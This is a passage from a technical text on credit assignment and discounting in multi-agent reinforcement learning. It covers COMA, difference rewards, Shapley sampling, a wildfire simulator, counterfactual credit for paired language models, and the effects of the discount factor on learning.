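This has the form of an Aristocrat Utility for a single step, with the expected return in place of the score. It avoids evaluating the enormous number of sequences because only the current action varies, and the critic's estimate covers the rest of the episode. It also avoids the self-consistency problem because the subtracted term depends on the policy but not on the action the agent took. The term therefore works as a policy-gradient baseline and contributes zero to the expected update, whatever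 the current probabilities are. A learner that stores action values would still have the problem, because it would keep mixing values based on old policies with new ones.

COMA's critic also takes little compute to run. Its input includes the other agents' actions, and it has one output for each of agent i's actions. With eight agents and 20 actions each, it needs 20 outputs, whereas a network with one output for every joint action would need 20⁸, or 25.6 billion. One pass through the critic provides every term in the formula for agent i.

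Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, where each unit saw only its surroundings. COMA performed better on average than other multi-agent methods with critics, and its best agents were competitive with centralised controllers that saw the full state.

If Q were exact, COMA's credit would rank an agent's current actions by the team's expected return, with the other agents' current actions held fixed. The credit would then be factored with respect to expected return at each step. A learned Q does not guarantee this ranking, because the formula requires accurate values for actions that the agent did not take and may rarely try.

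### Learning the reward instead of the return

Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* that a critic is needlessly difficult to learn. The critic's training target contains its own estimate for the next step, in the simplest case r + γQ(s′, a′), so each update to the estimate at s′ changes the target at s. The target also changes when the agents' policies change, because the return depends on what they do next.

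A reward model R̂(s, a) predicts only the team's immediate reward. If a joint action in some state earns 3 points, it still earns 3 after the agents have changed their policies and after the model has changed its predictions. The model can therefore learn by ordinary regression, reducing the squared gap between its predictions and the observed rewards. Agent i's difference reward is then

Δr_i = r − Σ π_i(b | s) R̂(s, (a_{−i}, b))

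The sum needs one prediction per action of agent i. The learner adds up these rewards, discounted, over the rest of the episode and uses the result in a policy-gradient update.

Castellini and colleagues compared this method with COMA on two 10-by-10 grids, with ten runs per setting. Agents spread out to cover landmarks in the multi-rover task and keep a randomly moving prey in sight in the predator-prey task. The reward model did better than COMA and the other learned methods with every team size. In the predator-prey task, it came close to a version that used the true reward function, while COMA with five or eight agents did worse than agents that learned independently. In larger multi-rover teams, the reward model fell short of the version with the true reward function, and its predictions for rarely visited situations were increasingly inaccurate.

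However, the method has a flaw that better predictions would not fix. The terms it subtracts for later steps depend on later states, which the agent's current action helps to determine. Castellini and colleagues say that the subtracted terms leave the expected policy update unchanged because they don't depend on the action, but this is true only of the term for the current step.

The difference reward subtracts the average reward over the agent's own choice of action, so at any later step its expected value is zero, whatever state the agent has reached. On average, later rewards therefore add nothing to the credit for the current action, and in expectation the method learns from immediate rewards alone, just like the truncated difference utility. For example, an agent gets no expected credit for a first move that earns no immediate reward but leads to a valuable token. The multi-rover task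 can partly hide this problem because its reward depends on the agents' distances to the landmarks at every step. COMA avoids the problem because its Q already includes later rewards.

### Sampling Shapley values

For a team of ten agents, an exact Shapley value averages over 3,628,800 joining orders and needs a score for each of the 1,024 subsets of the team. The usual shortcut is to sample some orders at random. In each order, the agents join one at a time, and each receives the change in the score when it joins. The designer then averages each agent's changes over the sampled orders.

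For ten agents, each order needs at most ten new scores, so 100 orders need at most 1,000. The estimated Shapley value is correct on average, and four times as many orders halve its typical error. The contributions within each order telescope, so the agents' estimates add up to the full team's score minus the empty team's, however few orders the designer samples. Better sampling cannot make the utility factored, because the exact Shapley value isn't factored either. Each subset needs a counterfactual score, so the method still requires a formula, a simulator or a learned model.

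### A wildfire that can be replayed

Researchers usually judge a critic by how well it predicts returns or how well the agents it trains perform. Neither test shows whether the critic credits individual actions correctly. Moghaddasi built a simulator, FLARE, that allows a direct check by saving any moment of a fire, including the state of the simulator's random number generator, and replaying it with different actions but the same random events.

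The simulated fire spreads at random over a 64-by-64 grid for up to 100 steps. Four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft each choose one of 20 combinations of a move and a way of fighting the fire. They share a reward equal to minus the burning added at each step.

For training, the simulator replays one step without the water or fireline that agent i applied. If x is the fire, P all the agents' treatments and ξ the random draw for the fire's spread, agent i's credit is

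d_i = r(x, P, ξ) − r(x, P_{−i}, ξ)

Using the same ξ in both terms makes the credit much less noisy. In a test under an earlier version of the rules, independent draws made the credit's variance 934 times larger, and 47% of the credits were negative even though treatments can't increase burning.

Moghaddasi trained agents with this simulator credit and with three other signals: the shared reward, a local reward for treating cells on or next to the fire, and the credit from a COMA-style critic. Each signal had eight training runs, all using versions of PPO, and each trained team then fought the same 30 new fires. The burn score measures how long cells burned, up to a cap, averaged over the map, so lower is better. The table gives the mean of the middle four runs for each signal.

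| Training signal | Burn score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 26.6% | 26.1–26.9% |
| Local reward | 24.7% | 24.0–25.8% |
| Simulator credit | 20.9% | 19.1–22.8% |
| COMA-style critic | 27.0% | 26.6–27.4% |

Simulator credit beat each of the other signals in all eight pairs of runs with the same random seed. The local reward also helped, but it rewards work near the fire even when that work prevents no burning. When two rule changes limited the ground crews' water and allowed firelines to start from burned ground, simulator credit reached 11.3%, compared with 21.2% for the shared reward.

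The one-step replay is exact, but its results don't sum to an exact difference utility for the episode. The fire at each step already reflects the agent's earlier actions, so a crew that puts out a fire early loses the credit it could have earned by fighting it longer. The replay also gives a fireline no credit for burning it prevents in later steps. Moves do receive credit for the work they make possible, because the learner adds up later rewards, and those rewards don't average to zero when the comparison is with no treatment instead of the agent's average action.

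The comparison with the critic is less controlled than the comparison between rewards, because it also changed how the learner computed advantages. Four of the eight agents trained with the critic had also stopped learning, because their action scores had moved outside the range the software allowed. Removing this limit didn't help, and the critic-trained agents still scored worse, at 27.3%, than those trained with the shared reward.

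Moghaddasi then tested the critics from the four runs that had not got stuck. At eight saved moments, the simulator tried each of every agent's 20 actions and played the episode to its end 16 times per action, using the same random events for all 20. The critics predicted the team's return well, with R² between 0.91 and 0.95, but the typical error in their credit was 9 to 16 times the credit that replay measured. With 64 replays per action and moments from earlier in the episode, the ratio rose to 20 to 42, because there was less noise to inflate the measured credit.

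A critic can predict returns well and still produce inaccurate credit, because it is trained on the outcome of only one of the 20 actions at each moment. If an agent would choose some untried action 10% of the time and the critic overestimates that action's value by 5 points, the credit for the action the agent took falls by 0.5, but the critic's fit to the observed returns doesn't change.

Credit that is uniformly too large need not harm learning, because PPO rescales it. Learning depends on which actions the critic prefers, and the replays were too noisy to show the correct order, even with 256 replays per action for one critic. But each critic ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, with median rank correlations of about 0.98 between agents. Untrained critics did the same. In a small trial with three runs, Moghaddasi gave each type of agent its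 own output layer and trained the critic on replayed outcomes of actions the agents had not taken. The rankings became much less alike, but the burn score was still 26.9%, so near-identical rankings alone don't explain why the critic failed.

The result agrees with Castellini and colleagues' finding that exact difference rewards outperform COMA. This result doesn't rule out critics for other tasks. In FLARE, random changes in the fire can affect the return far more than one agent's choice does, which makes small differences between actions particularly hard to learn.

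### Removing one language model from a team

Replays are easier to arrange for teams of language models, because the text written so far can serve as the saved state. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, use an even simpler counterfactual. Their method, CCPO, trains a pair of models on mathematics problems. A Thinker writes out some reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. To measure the Thinker's contribution, the Solver also answers the problem alone:

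Δ_Thinker = R_joint − R_solo

This requires one extra answer and check for each joint attempt. It lets the teammate react to the agent's absence, which deleting moves from a record does not. The solo answer doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote, so the raw difference is factored for the Thinker and leaves its expected policy update unchanged.

Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so the Solver has no counterfactual of its own. Its reward is a weighted mixture of the rescaled joint and solo results, with more weight on the joint result if the Thinker has been helpful in the past. This mixture is not guaranteed to be factored. Li and colleagues avoid Shapley values because they require scoring many subsets of agents, and they acknowledge that removing one agent can misjudge contributions when the agents interact strongly.

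Four pairs were trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that compares several attempts at the same problem. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with a shared reward and then with CCPO.

| Model | MATH500 | AMC23 | Gaokao 2023 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 → 61.0 | 20.0 → 35.0 | 43.9 → 41.6 | 13.6 → 14.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 → 53.4 | 25.0 → 35.0 | 38.7 → 39.5 | 16.5 → 20.2 |
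| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 → 77.6 | 57.5 → 45.0 | 57.7 → 59.7 | 24.6 → 26.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 → 79.4 | 42.5 → 52.5 | 58.7 → 57.4 | 26.8 → 27.9 |

On a fifth test, AIME25, CCPO did worse than the shared reward for both models with reported results. The gains on MATH500, which resembles the training problems, are consistent but small. With 500 questions, each percentage has a standard error of about 2 points, and each result comes from a single training run. CCPO also used more computation than the shared reward.

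It is unclear whether the counterfactual caused the gains. Li and colleagues show that subtracting the solo result can reduce noise compared with subtracting nothing, but GRPO already subtracts the average reward for each problem. The solo answers are separate random samples, so they also add noise. Suppose all four joint attempts at a problem are correct, but two of the four solo answers happen to be wrong. With a shared reward, the Thinker's four texts receive equal credit and GRPO makes no change. With CCPO, GRPO reinforces the two texts paired with wrong solo answers and discourages the other two, even though the solo answers were sampled independently of the texts. Subtracting the average solo result from every attempt would remove this noise, but it would also make the counterfactual irrelevant, because GRPO compares attempts within the group and the same subtraction from each would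 cancel out.

The Solver's reward also differs between the two methods, because CCPO includes the Solver's solo results, and this may account for some of the improvement. The trained Solvers do use the Thinker. When Li and colleagues removed it at test time, accuracy on MATH500 fell by 4.6 points for Qwen2.5 1.5B, 1.4 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.6 for Qwen2.5 7B.

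## Discounting and the cost of undiscounted sums

The step rewards described so far add up to the score of an episode only when γ is 1. Many learners still use a γ of 0.95 or 0.99, because undiscounted sums can make learning slower, noisier or unstable. Lowering γ also changes what the agent learns to do.

### What a discounted learner maximises

Consider the plain gains r_t = U_{t+1} − U_t. In the discounted sum, each middle score U_t appears with a plus sign at weight γ^{t−1} and with a minus sign at weight γ^t, which leaves (1 − γ)γ^{t−1} U_t. The total is

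Σ γ^t (U_{t+1} − U_t) = γ^{T−1} U_T − U_0 + (1 − γ) Σ γ^{t−1} U_t

where t runs from 0 to T − 1 on the left and from 1 to T − 1 on the right. At γ = 1 the last term vanishes and the telescoping total U_T − U_0 returns.

The weights on U_1 to U_T add up to 1, so a discounted learner maximises a weighted average of all the prefix scores. The final score has weight γ^{T−1}, and among the other scores, earlier ones have larger weights. The final score's weight was 63% in 't Hoen and Bohte's replication, which used γ = 0.95 and ten steps, and would be about 0.004% with γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps.

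The same weights describe an episode that might end after any step with probability 1 − γ, with the score at that point being final. If a rover can fail this way, a discounted sum of gains is the right objective. If the episode always runs to its end, the discount favours early gains for no good reason. Suppose one plan gains 4 points on the first of 20 steps and nothing afterwards, and another gains 10 points on the last step and nothing before it. With γ = 0.9, the first plan is worth 4 and the second 1.35.

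Discounting also makes a temporary lead valuable in itself. In the earlier checkers example, an agent that goes four pieces ahead and then loses receives +4 and later −4, which cancel without discounting. If γ is 0.99 and the agent keeps the lead for 70 steps, the two rewards together are worth about 2 points when it takes the lead, which is more than a win if a win counts as 1.

### The wrong token below γ = 2/3

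In the six-square world, agent 2 can take the token worth 10 that agent 1 would have reached one step later, or fetch the token worth 5. Its Wonderful Life rewards are +10 and −10 for the larger token, and 0 and 5 for the smaller one. Discounting shrinks the −10 but not the +10 that came before it:

- Taking the larger token is worth 10 − 10γ.
- Fetching the smaller token is worth 5γ.

The first value is higher when γ is below 2/3. At γ = 0.5, the values are 5 and 2.5, so a learner with perfect estimates chooses the move that holds the team at 10 instead of 15. At γ = 0.9, the values are 1 and 4.5, and the learner chooses correctly.

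The full team reward has the same threshold, because the team's discounted gains are 10 in the first case and 15γ in the second, and subtracting what agent 1 would have gained alone lowers both by 10γ. The difference utility therefore stays aligned with the team's *discounted* total. The problem is that this total no longer ranks outcomes by the tokens collected.

Longer delays make the problem worse. If an agent takes a token worth v that a teammate would have taken k steps later, it adds nothing to the final score, but its discounted reward is

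v − γ^k v = v(1 − γ^k)

At γ = 0.99 and k = 70, this reward is about half the token's value. In the replication's ten-step episodes, the delay could be at most nine steps. At γ = 0.95, a nine-step delay leaves an agent 37% of the value of a token that its teammate would have collected anyway. Cutting the reward to 1% of the token's value at a delay of 70 steps would require a γ of about 0.99986.

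The threshold for choosing the wrong token rises in the same way. If agent 1 would arrive 70 steps later instead of one, and the smaller token is also 70 steps away, agent 2 prefers the larger token whenever γ^70 is below 2/3. The designer then needs a γ of at least 0.9943, so 0.99 is too low. An undiscounted sum avoids the problem for delays of any length.

### A reward that survives discounting

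If every episode has the same length, a small change to the reward restores the correct ranking. Let the reward for step t be γU_{t+1} − U_t, which is the shaping term with the prefix score as the potential. Its discounted sum is

Σ γ^t (γU_{t+1} − U_t) = γ^T U_T − U_0

This is the only reward here, so the final score must stay in the return. If T and U_0 are fixed, γ^T is the same positive number for every policy, so the policy with the highest average return also has the highest average final score. For an objective J that the agent should lower, Nasrin gives the corresponding term J_t − γJ_{t+1}.

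In the six-square world, if agent 2 takes the larger token, its difference utility has prefix scores of 0, 10 and 0. The new rewards are 10γ and −10, and their discounted total is 10γ − 10γ = 0. If agent 2 takes the smaller token, the prefix scores are 0, 0 and 5, and the discounted total is 5γ². The better plan, taking the smaller token, now has the higher discounted total for any γ above zero.

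The repair fails when episodes differ in length, because γ^T then differs too. With γ = 0.99, a score of 10 after ten steps is worth 9.04, and a score of 12 after 40 steps is worth 8.03, so the learner prefers to finish early with the lower score. When scores are negative, it prefers to finish late with the lower score, because −10 after 40 steps is worth −6.69 and −8 after ten steps is worth −7.24. Giving the whole score at the end doesn't help, because the discount on that reward also depends on when the episode ends.

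A designer can pad short episodes with idle steps up to a common length. In the example, this adds 30 steps to the ten-step episode, each with a reward of 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1. The episode's return falls to 6.69, below the 8.03 of the better-scoring episode.

Even with a fixed episode length, matched discounts shrink the differences that the learner has to detect. If two plans differ by 5 points in their final scores, their returns from the first step differ by only 5γ^T, which is about 0.0002 points at γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000. Small estimation errors can easily hide a difference of that size, so the learner may never find the ranking, even though it is correct in theory.

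### How updates settle without a discount

Setting γ to 1 removes these distortions but also removes a guarantee that one-step learners rely on. Suppose two tables of value estimates differ by at most 8 points in any state, and a learner replaces every estimate in both with its exact expected target. The rewards are the same for both tables, so the targets differ only in their next-state estimates, which are multiplied by γ. The new tables therefore differ by at most 8γ points, which is a tighter bound than 8 only if γ is below 1.

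This shrinking of errors is called a contraction. At γ = 0.9, 44 rounds of updates cut any initial error at least a hundredfold, while at γ = 0.99 this takes 459 rounds. At γ = 1 the factor is 1, so the errors need not shrink. For example, if two states lead only to each other and never give a reward, their true values are zero. If both estimates start at 5, every undiscounted target is also 5, so the error never shrinks. With γ = 0.9, the estimates fall to 4.5, then 4.05, and continue towards zero.

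When episodes end, learning can be stable without a discount. De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026), in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, prove that a one-step learner's estimates for a fixed policy converge at γ = 1 in episodic tasks, whether the estimates are kept in a table or are linear in a set of features. Their proof joins successive episodes into one endless chain in which every terminal state has a value of zero. Averaging over next states can preserve the overall size of an error only if the error is the same in every state. The error is zero at the terminal state, so an error that kept its size would have to be zero everywhere.

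How fast the values converge then depends on how soon episodes end. If every episode has T steps and the state includes the step number, one round of exact updates corrects the values at the last step, the next round corrects those at the step before it, and T rounds correct them all. This is the same slow backward spread as in the ten-step corridor.

An undiscounted sum may also have no finite value if a policy never finishes. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, no return can exceed 100, but an undiscounted agent that earns 1 per step forever has an infinite return. Telescoped gains reduce this problem because their running total is always U_t − U_0, which can't exceed the range of U in size. The total may still not converge, though. If an agent keeps raising its score by 10 and lowering it again, the total alternates between 10 and 0, so there is no final value to compare.

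### Counting the steps that remain

In a fixed-length episode without discounting, the value of a position depends on the time left. If a token worth 10 is five steps away, the position is worth 10 with five steps left and nothing with four. An agent that observes only its coordinates must use one estimate for both cases.

Adding the step number to the state solves this but enlarges the table, so each entry gets fewer visits. On Tumer and Agogino's 20-by-20 grid, an agent's 400 coordinates become up to 8,000 combinations of place and time, and on the 32-by-32 grid, 1,024 become 32,768. A discounted learner can often leave out the step number when the end is far away. At γ = 0.9, any reward more than 100 steps ahead has a weight below 0.00003, so it hardly matters whether 500 or 900 steps remain.

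How a learner should treat a time limit depends on why the limit exists. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers tasks that have no natural time limit but that researchers cut into short episodes for training. The paper describes treating such a cut as a real ending as a common mistake, because the learner then ignores the rewards that would have followed. It proposes adding the learner's value estimate for the last state to the target, as if the episode had continued.

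This remedy would usually be wrong for a whole-episode score. If the designer counts only the tokens collected in 20 steps, a token the agent would have reached on step 21 adds nothing to the score. The learner should use a next-state value of zero at the end of the episode and be given the number of steps left.

### Noise in long episodes

An undiscounted return also includes every later reward, and its noise, at full weight. How much noise this adds depends on whether the errors in different rewards accumulate or cancel.

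If each reward has independent noise with variance σ², an undiscounted return over T steps has variance Tσ². With discounting the variance is

σ² (1 − γ^{2T}) / (1 − γ²)

which can't exceed σ²/(1 − γ²), however long the episode. At γ = 0.99 the limit is about 50σ².

For telescoped gains, suppose instead that the designer measures each prefix score U_t with an independent error e_t. The reward for a step then contains the error e_{t+1} − e_t. These errors also telescope over the episode, leaving e_T − e_0, which has variance 2σ² for any episode length. The table gives the standard deviation of the return from the first step when σ is 1.

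| Steps | Independent reward noise, γ = 1 | Independent reward noise, γ = 0.99 | Noisy prefix scores, γ = 1 | Noisy prefix scores, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.0 | 6.6 | 1.41 | 1.07 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 7.1 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 7.1 | 1.41 | 1.00 |

Discounting makes a large difference in the first case and a small one in the second. The small reduction also has a serious drawback, because most of it comes from giving the final score less weight.

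Real differences between episodes also stay bounded. The return from step t is U_T − U_t. If U lies between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of this return is at most 0.5 for an agent that knows U_t. In a game between equal players, let U_t be the true probability of winning after t moves. The variances of the per-move gains add up to exactly 0.25, the variance of the final result, whether the game lasts 20 moves or 2,000.

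This bound doesn't make long tasks easy, because one action's effect may be small compared with the range of U. In the earlier task that counts successes over 20 steps, the standard deviation of the score was about 2.2, and with 2,000 coin flips it would be about 22. Dividing the 2,000-step score by 2,000 puts it between 0 and 1 but shrinks the first action's effect by the same factor, so that action is as hard to judge as before.

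### Learning when the total reward is at most 1

Theorists have asked whether long episodes are harder to learn from even when the total reward can't grow with their length. Earlier work usually assumed that each reward lies between 0 and 1, so a 1,000-step episode can earn up to 1,000 and mistakes in it lose more reward. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) instead follows Jiang and Agarwal's 2018 proposal that rewards be nonnegative and sum to at most 1 per episode. This allows a fair comparison between short and long tasks. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds that this condition also suits sparse rewards, since the whole amount may arrive in one step.

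Regret, the standard measure, is the best policy's expected score minus that of the learner's policy, summed over K episodes. With S states and A actions, no learner can guarantee regret below the order of √(SAK). The same limit applies to contextual bandits, where each episode consists of one choice. The question is how much a horizon of H steps adds to this limit.

The answers improved quickly. *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge* (2019) gave a bound whose main term does not depend on H apart from logarithms. *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2022) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm whose regret does not depend on H at all, but the bound was of the order of √(S⁹A³K). In July 2026, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*,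 reduced it to the order of

√(SAK) + S⁸A³

leaving out logarithms of S, A, K and the failure probability. For large K, the main term matches the bandit limit. With ten states and four actions, it is 40,000 times smaller than the 2022 bound.

One step in their argument shows how the dependence on the horizon can disappear. A learner has to estimate transitions accurately enough for every value function it may need, one for each number of steps remaining. But when rewards are never negative, having fewer steps left cannot raise a state's best value. If all values are rounded down to multiples of 0.1, each state's value can fall at most ten times as the end approaches. Ten states therefore produce at most 101 different tables of rounded values, even in an episode of a million steps. Zhou and colleagues need a more careful form of rounding, because this simple one can add variance.

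The result removes the horizon from the bound, but this has limited practical value. With ten states and four actions, S⁸A³ is 6.4 billion. Regret cannot exceed the number of episodes, so the bound is uninformative until the learner has played billions of them. Zhou and colleagues also list an earlier bound of the order of √(SAK log H) + S²A log H. Its second term is only about 5,500 for a million-step episode, so the older guarantee is much stronger at any ordinary horizon.

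The theory also covers only some of the rewards in the earlier sections. The team's token gains are never negative, and dividing them by the total value of the tokens keeps their sum at or below 1. But for these gains to depend only on the state, the state must record which squares are empty, which makes S enormous. Wonderful Life rewards and the gains for a minimum objective can be negative, so the argument about falling values doesn't apply to them.

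The bounds also assume that the transition probabilities are the same at every step. If they can change from step to step, a penalty that grows with √H is generally unavoidable. Accounting for the number of steps remaining is less of a problem, because the algorithm learns one set of transitions and uses it to plan separately for each number of steps remaining, whereas a Q-learner has to learn every pair of state and time step from scratch.

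### Discounting as protection against too little data

Although a low γ compromises the objective, it can produce a better policy by the designer's measure when the learner has little data. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) separates the discount factor that defines success, γ_eval, from the one the agent uses to plan. The agent estimates the task's transition probabilities from n samples of each action in each state and follows the best policy in this estimated model.

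With few samples, such an agent overfits by finding a policy that exploits errors in the model. A lower planning γ leaves it fewer policies to choose from. At γ = 0 only immediate rewards count, so with known rewards and no ties, exactly one policy is best, whatever the transitions. Jiang and colleagues prove that the set of policies that could be best for some transitions never shrinks as γ rises. With ten states and two actions, this set normally grows from 1 to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

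Let N_γ be the number of policies in this set and R_max the largest reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss from planning with γ is at most

R_max [1/(1 − γ_eval) − 1/(1 − γ)] + [2R_max/(1 − γ)²] √( ln(2SA N_γ/δ) / 2n )

The first term is the loss from planning for the wrong horizon, which falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The second is the loss from errors in the model, which rises with γ and falls with more data. The best γ is often an intermediate value, and it moves towards γ_eval as n grows.

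In 2015, Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random tasks with ten states and two actions, with γ_eval = 0.99. The agents learned their models from 5 to 50 sequences of ten random moves. The best planning γ could be lower than 0.99, and it tended to rise with the amount of data.

The formula predicts the direction of the effect, but its bound is too loose to use for choosing γ. With 20 samples per action, γ = 0.9 and a 5% failure probability, it bounds the loss in these tasks at about 200 R_max, although no policy can lose more than 100 R_max. At γ_eval = 1 the first term is infinite, so the result supports discounting an episode's score only by analogy.

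Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, found a more exact equivalence that does extend to γ_eval = 1. They consider a one-step learner that estimates the value of a fixed policy. Running it with a lower γ produces exactly the same sequence of estimates as running it with γ_eval and adding the penalty

λ V(s)², where λ = (γ_eval − γ) / 2γ

to the squared error that it minimises, if the designer also multiplies the rewards by γ_eval/γ and the step size by γ/γ_eval. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.9 thus amounts to a penalty of about 0.056 V(s)² with rewards 11% larger. The penalty pulls large estimates towards zero, as standard methods against overfitting do. States that appear rarely in the data get less of it, although their estimates are often the least reliable.

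Amit and colleagues tested this in 2020 on 1,000 random 4-by-4 grid worlds and averaged the results. A lower γ reduced the error most when the data were scarce, when they covered the states evenly, and when the agent moved slowly between different parts of the grid. An ordinary penalty on the squared parameters helped about as much in these small tasks, but it doesn't avoid the bias. Amit and colleagues show that this penalty is equivalent to lowering γ when the values are stored in a table and the data are evenly spread.

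*Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the bias in terms of the agent's model. Planning with γ = 0.9 gives the same policy as planning with γ = 0.99 in a model where one move in eleven lands in a random state. The lower γ makes the agent act as if its predictions were less reliable, which is sensible if it has seen little data.

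Agent 2's penalty for taking its teammate's token arrives late and depends on what the teammate does, so a few episodes may give a poor estimate of it. A low γ reduces the effect of that error by giving the penalty less weight. But with step gains, if γ stays below 2/3, agent 2 will choose the wrong token even after unlimited training. The case for discounting is therefore strongest early in training, and a designer can raise γ as the data accumulate.

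### Learning several horizons at once

Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Separating value functions across time-scales*, note that OpenAI had trained a system in this way in 2018, starting with a small discount factor and gradually raising it. Their own method learns values for short and long horizons at the same time. They start from an error bound by Kearns and Singh for learners that add up k rewards before using an estimate. With rewards of at most 1, the largest error after a round of updates is at most

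ε (1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ) + γ^k × (largest error before the round)

where ε shrinks as the number of samples grows. For k = 100 and γ = 0.99, sampling noise contributes up to 63ε and the old error shrinks to 37% of its size. At γ = 1 the noise term is 100ε and the old error doesn't shrink. Short horizons are easier on both counts.

Romoff and colleagues therefore choose a rising series of discount factors γ_0 to γ_Z and learn the differences between successive value functions:

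W_0 = V_{γ_0}, and W_z = V_{γ_z} − V_{γ_{z−1}}

These differences, W, telescope across discount factors, just as the gains telescope across steps, so they add up to the value for the longest horizon. For example, if an agent earns 1 point per step forever, discount factors of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 give values of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The differences are 1, 1, 2 and 4, which add up to 8.

Each difference has its own one-step target:

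(γ_z − γ_{z−1}) V_{γ_{z−1}}(s′) + γ_z W_z(s′)

In effect, the value for the next shorter horizon serves as the reward. If every part uses the same step size and the same number of rewards, a tabular learner gets exactly the same result as it would with one value function. The benefit comes from using fewer rewards for the short horizons, which reduces noise but adds bias, because errors in the short-horizon values feed into the longer ones.

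In 2019, Romoff and colleagues added the method to PPO and compared it with standard PPO on nine Atari games, with ten training runs each. The table lists the average scores late in training, ordered by how often each game gives a reward.

| Game | Rewards per 100 steps | PPO | PPO with separate horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wor | 1.07 | 3,408 | 2,118 |
| Zaxxon | 1.15 | 7,366 | 396 |
| Amidar | 4.63 | 575 | 731 |
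| Frostbite | 5.04 | 294 | 292 |
| Bank Heist | 6.30 | 1,190 | 1,183 |
| Alien | 11.33 | 1,315 | 1,606 |
| Q*bert | 12.26 | 11,735 | 13,428 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 13.27 | 1,888 | 2,273 |
| Hero | 13.46 | 21,038 | 29,074 |

The method did best where rewards were frequent and much worse in the two games where they were rare. A plausible reason is that short-horizon values contain little information when most steps earn nothing, yet the longer-horizon values still build on them. In those two games, lengthening the shortest horizon brought performance back to the level of standard PPO.

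Nine games are a small sample, but the pattern suggests that separate horizons work better when the designer has already split the score into frequent gains than when the score arrives at the end. The longest horizon in the tuned versions was 100 steps (γ = 0.99), so they do not show how the method works with an undiscounted sum.

### Centering rewards in episodes that end

Reward centering makes long-horizon values easier to learn by subtracting the average reward from every reward. In a task that never ends, this keeps the undiscounted sum from growing without limit. It also helps discounted learners by removing an offset that all their values share. If an agent earns 1 point per step on average and γ is 0.99, that offset is 100, while the differences that matter for its choices may be only a few points.

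In an episodic task, subtracting a constant from every reward can change the best policy, because longer episodes lose more. If the constant is large enough, the agent does best by ending the episode as soon as possible. De Asis and colleagues solve this by treating centering as potential-based shaping. They give every non-terminal state a potential of b/(1 − γ) and every terminal state a potential of zero. The agent then loses b on each ordinary step and b/(1 − γ) on the last one. With b = 1 and γ = 0.9, it loses 1 point on each ordinary step and 10 on the last. After discounting, the total loss is 10 points for an episode of any length, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

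This version divides by zero at γ = 1, so De Asis and colleagues also give one with a flat potential of b. It subtracts (1 − γ)b from the reward on each ordinary step and b on the last step. Without discounting, only the last step's reward changes. The learner in effect stores each state's value as a shared number b plus the state's difference from b, and it updates b with the same errors it uses for its other estimates. The constant shifts of Müller and Kudenko also use a flat potential, but they fix it before training.

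In a 10-by-10 grid world with a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.9, centering made Q-learning much faster. The best policy's values there run from −1 next to the goal to about −8.5 at the start. When the only reward was 1 at the goal, all values lay between 0 and 1, and centering made little difference.

De Asis and colleagues then added centering to two deep learners that update after every step without storing past data. Centering improved results in four of five small Atari-like games and made no clear difference in the fifth, Breakout. In five simulated robot tasks, it helped considerably in two and did no harm in the other three. They separately tried a range of step sizes for b and reported the best, which somewhat favours the centered learners.

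These experiments used γ = 0.9 or 0.99. The undiscounted version has the convergence proof described earlier, but only for a fixed policy, and De Asis and colleagues did not test it. The grid-world results suggest that this version would matter most when step gains are always negative, as when an agent is penalized for the length it adds to a tour, because the values are then far from zero, where estimates often start.

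## Learning step rewards from final scores alone

The gains described so far need a score for every unfinished episode, such as the value of the tokens collected up to that point. Some tasks have no useful score of this kind. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of molecule design, where a chemist can test the target property only after the last modification. A learner can still use finished episodes and their scores to predict the final score of an unfinished one.

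### The expected result as a prefix score

Let the prefix utility be the average final score of all episodes that start with the same t steps and continue under the agent's current policy π:

U_t = E_π[U | the first t steps]

Here U_t is the expected final score, so it accounts for what is likely to happen next, which a truncated score does not. U_T is still the actual score. The reward for a step is still U_{t+1} − U_t, which is now the change in the expected score.

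Suppose that a four-step task scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, and that this attempt succeeds:

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score afterwards | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Reward | – | 0.3 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.7 |

The rewards add up to 0.5, which is the final score minus the starting expectation. If the attempt had failed at the last step, the last reward would have been −0.3 and the total −0.5.

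These changes are noisy samples of the advantage. If the state is Markov and the only reward comes at the end, U_t equals V(s_t), and the reward splits into two parts:

U_{t+1} − U_t = A(s_t, a_t) + [U_{t+1} − Q(s_t, a_t)]

The term in brackets is luck, which averages to zero once the agent has chosen its action. If the last action in the example had a 0.4 chance of success, its advantage was 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and the other 0.6 of its reward was luck. A learner recovers the advantage by averaging the reward over many visits to the same state.

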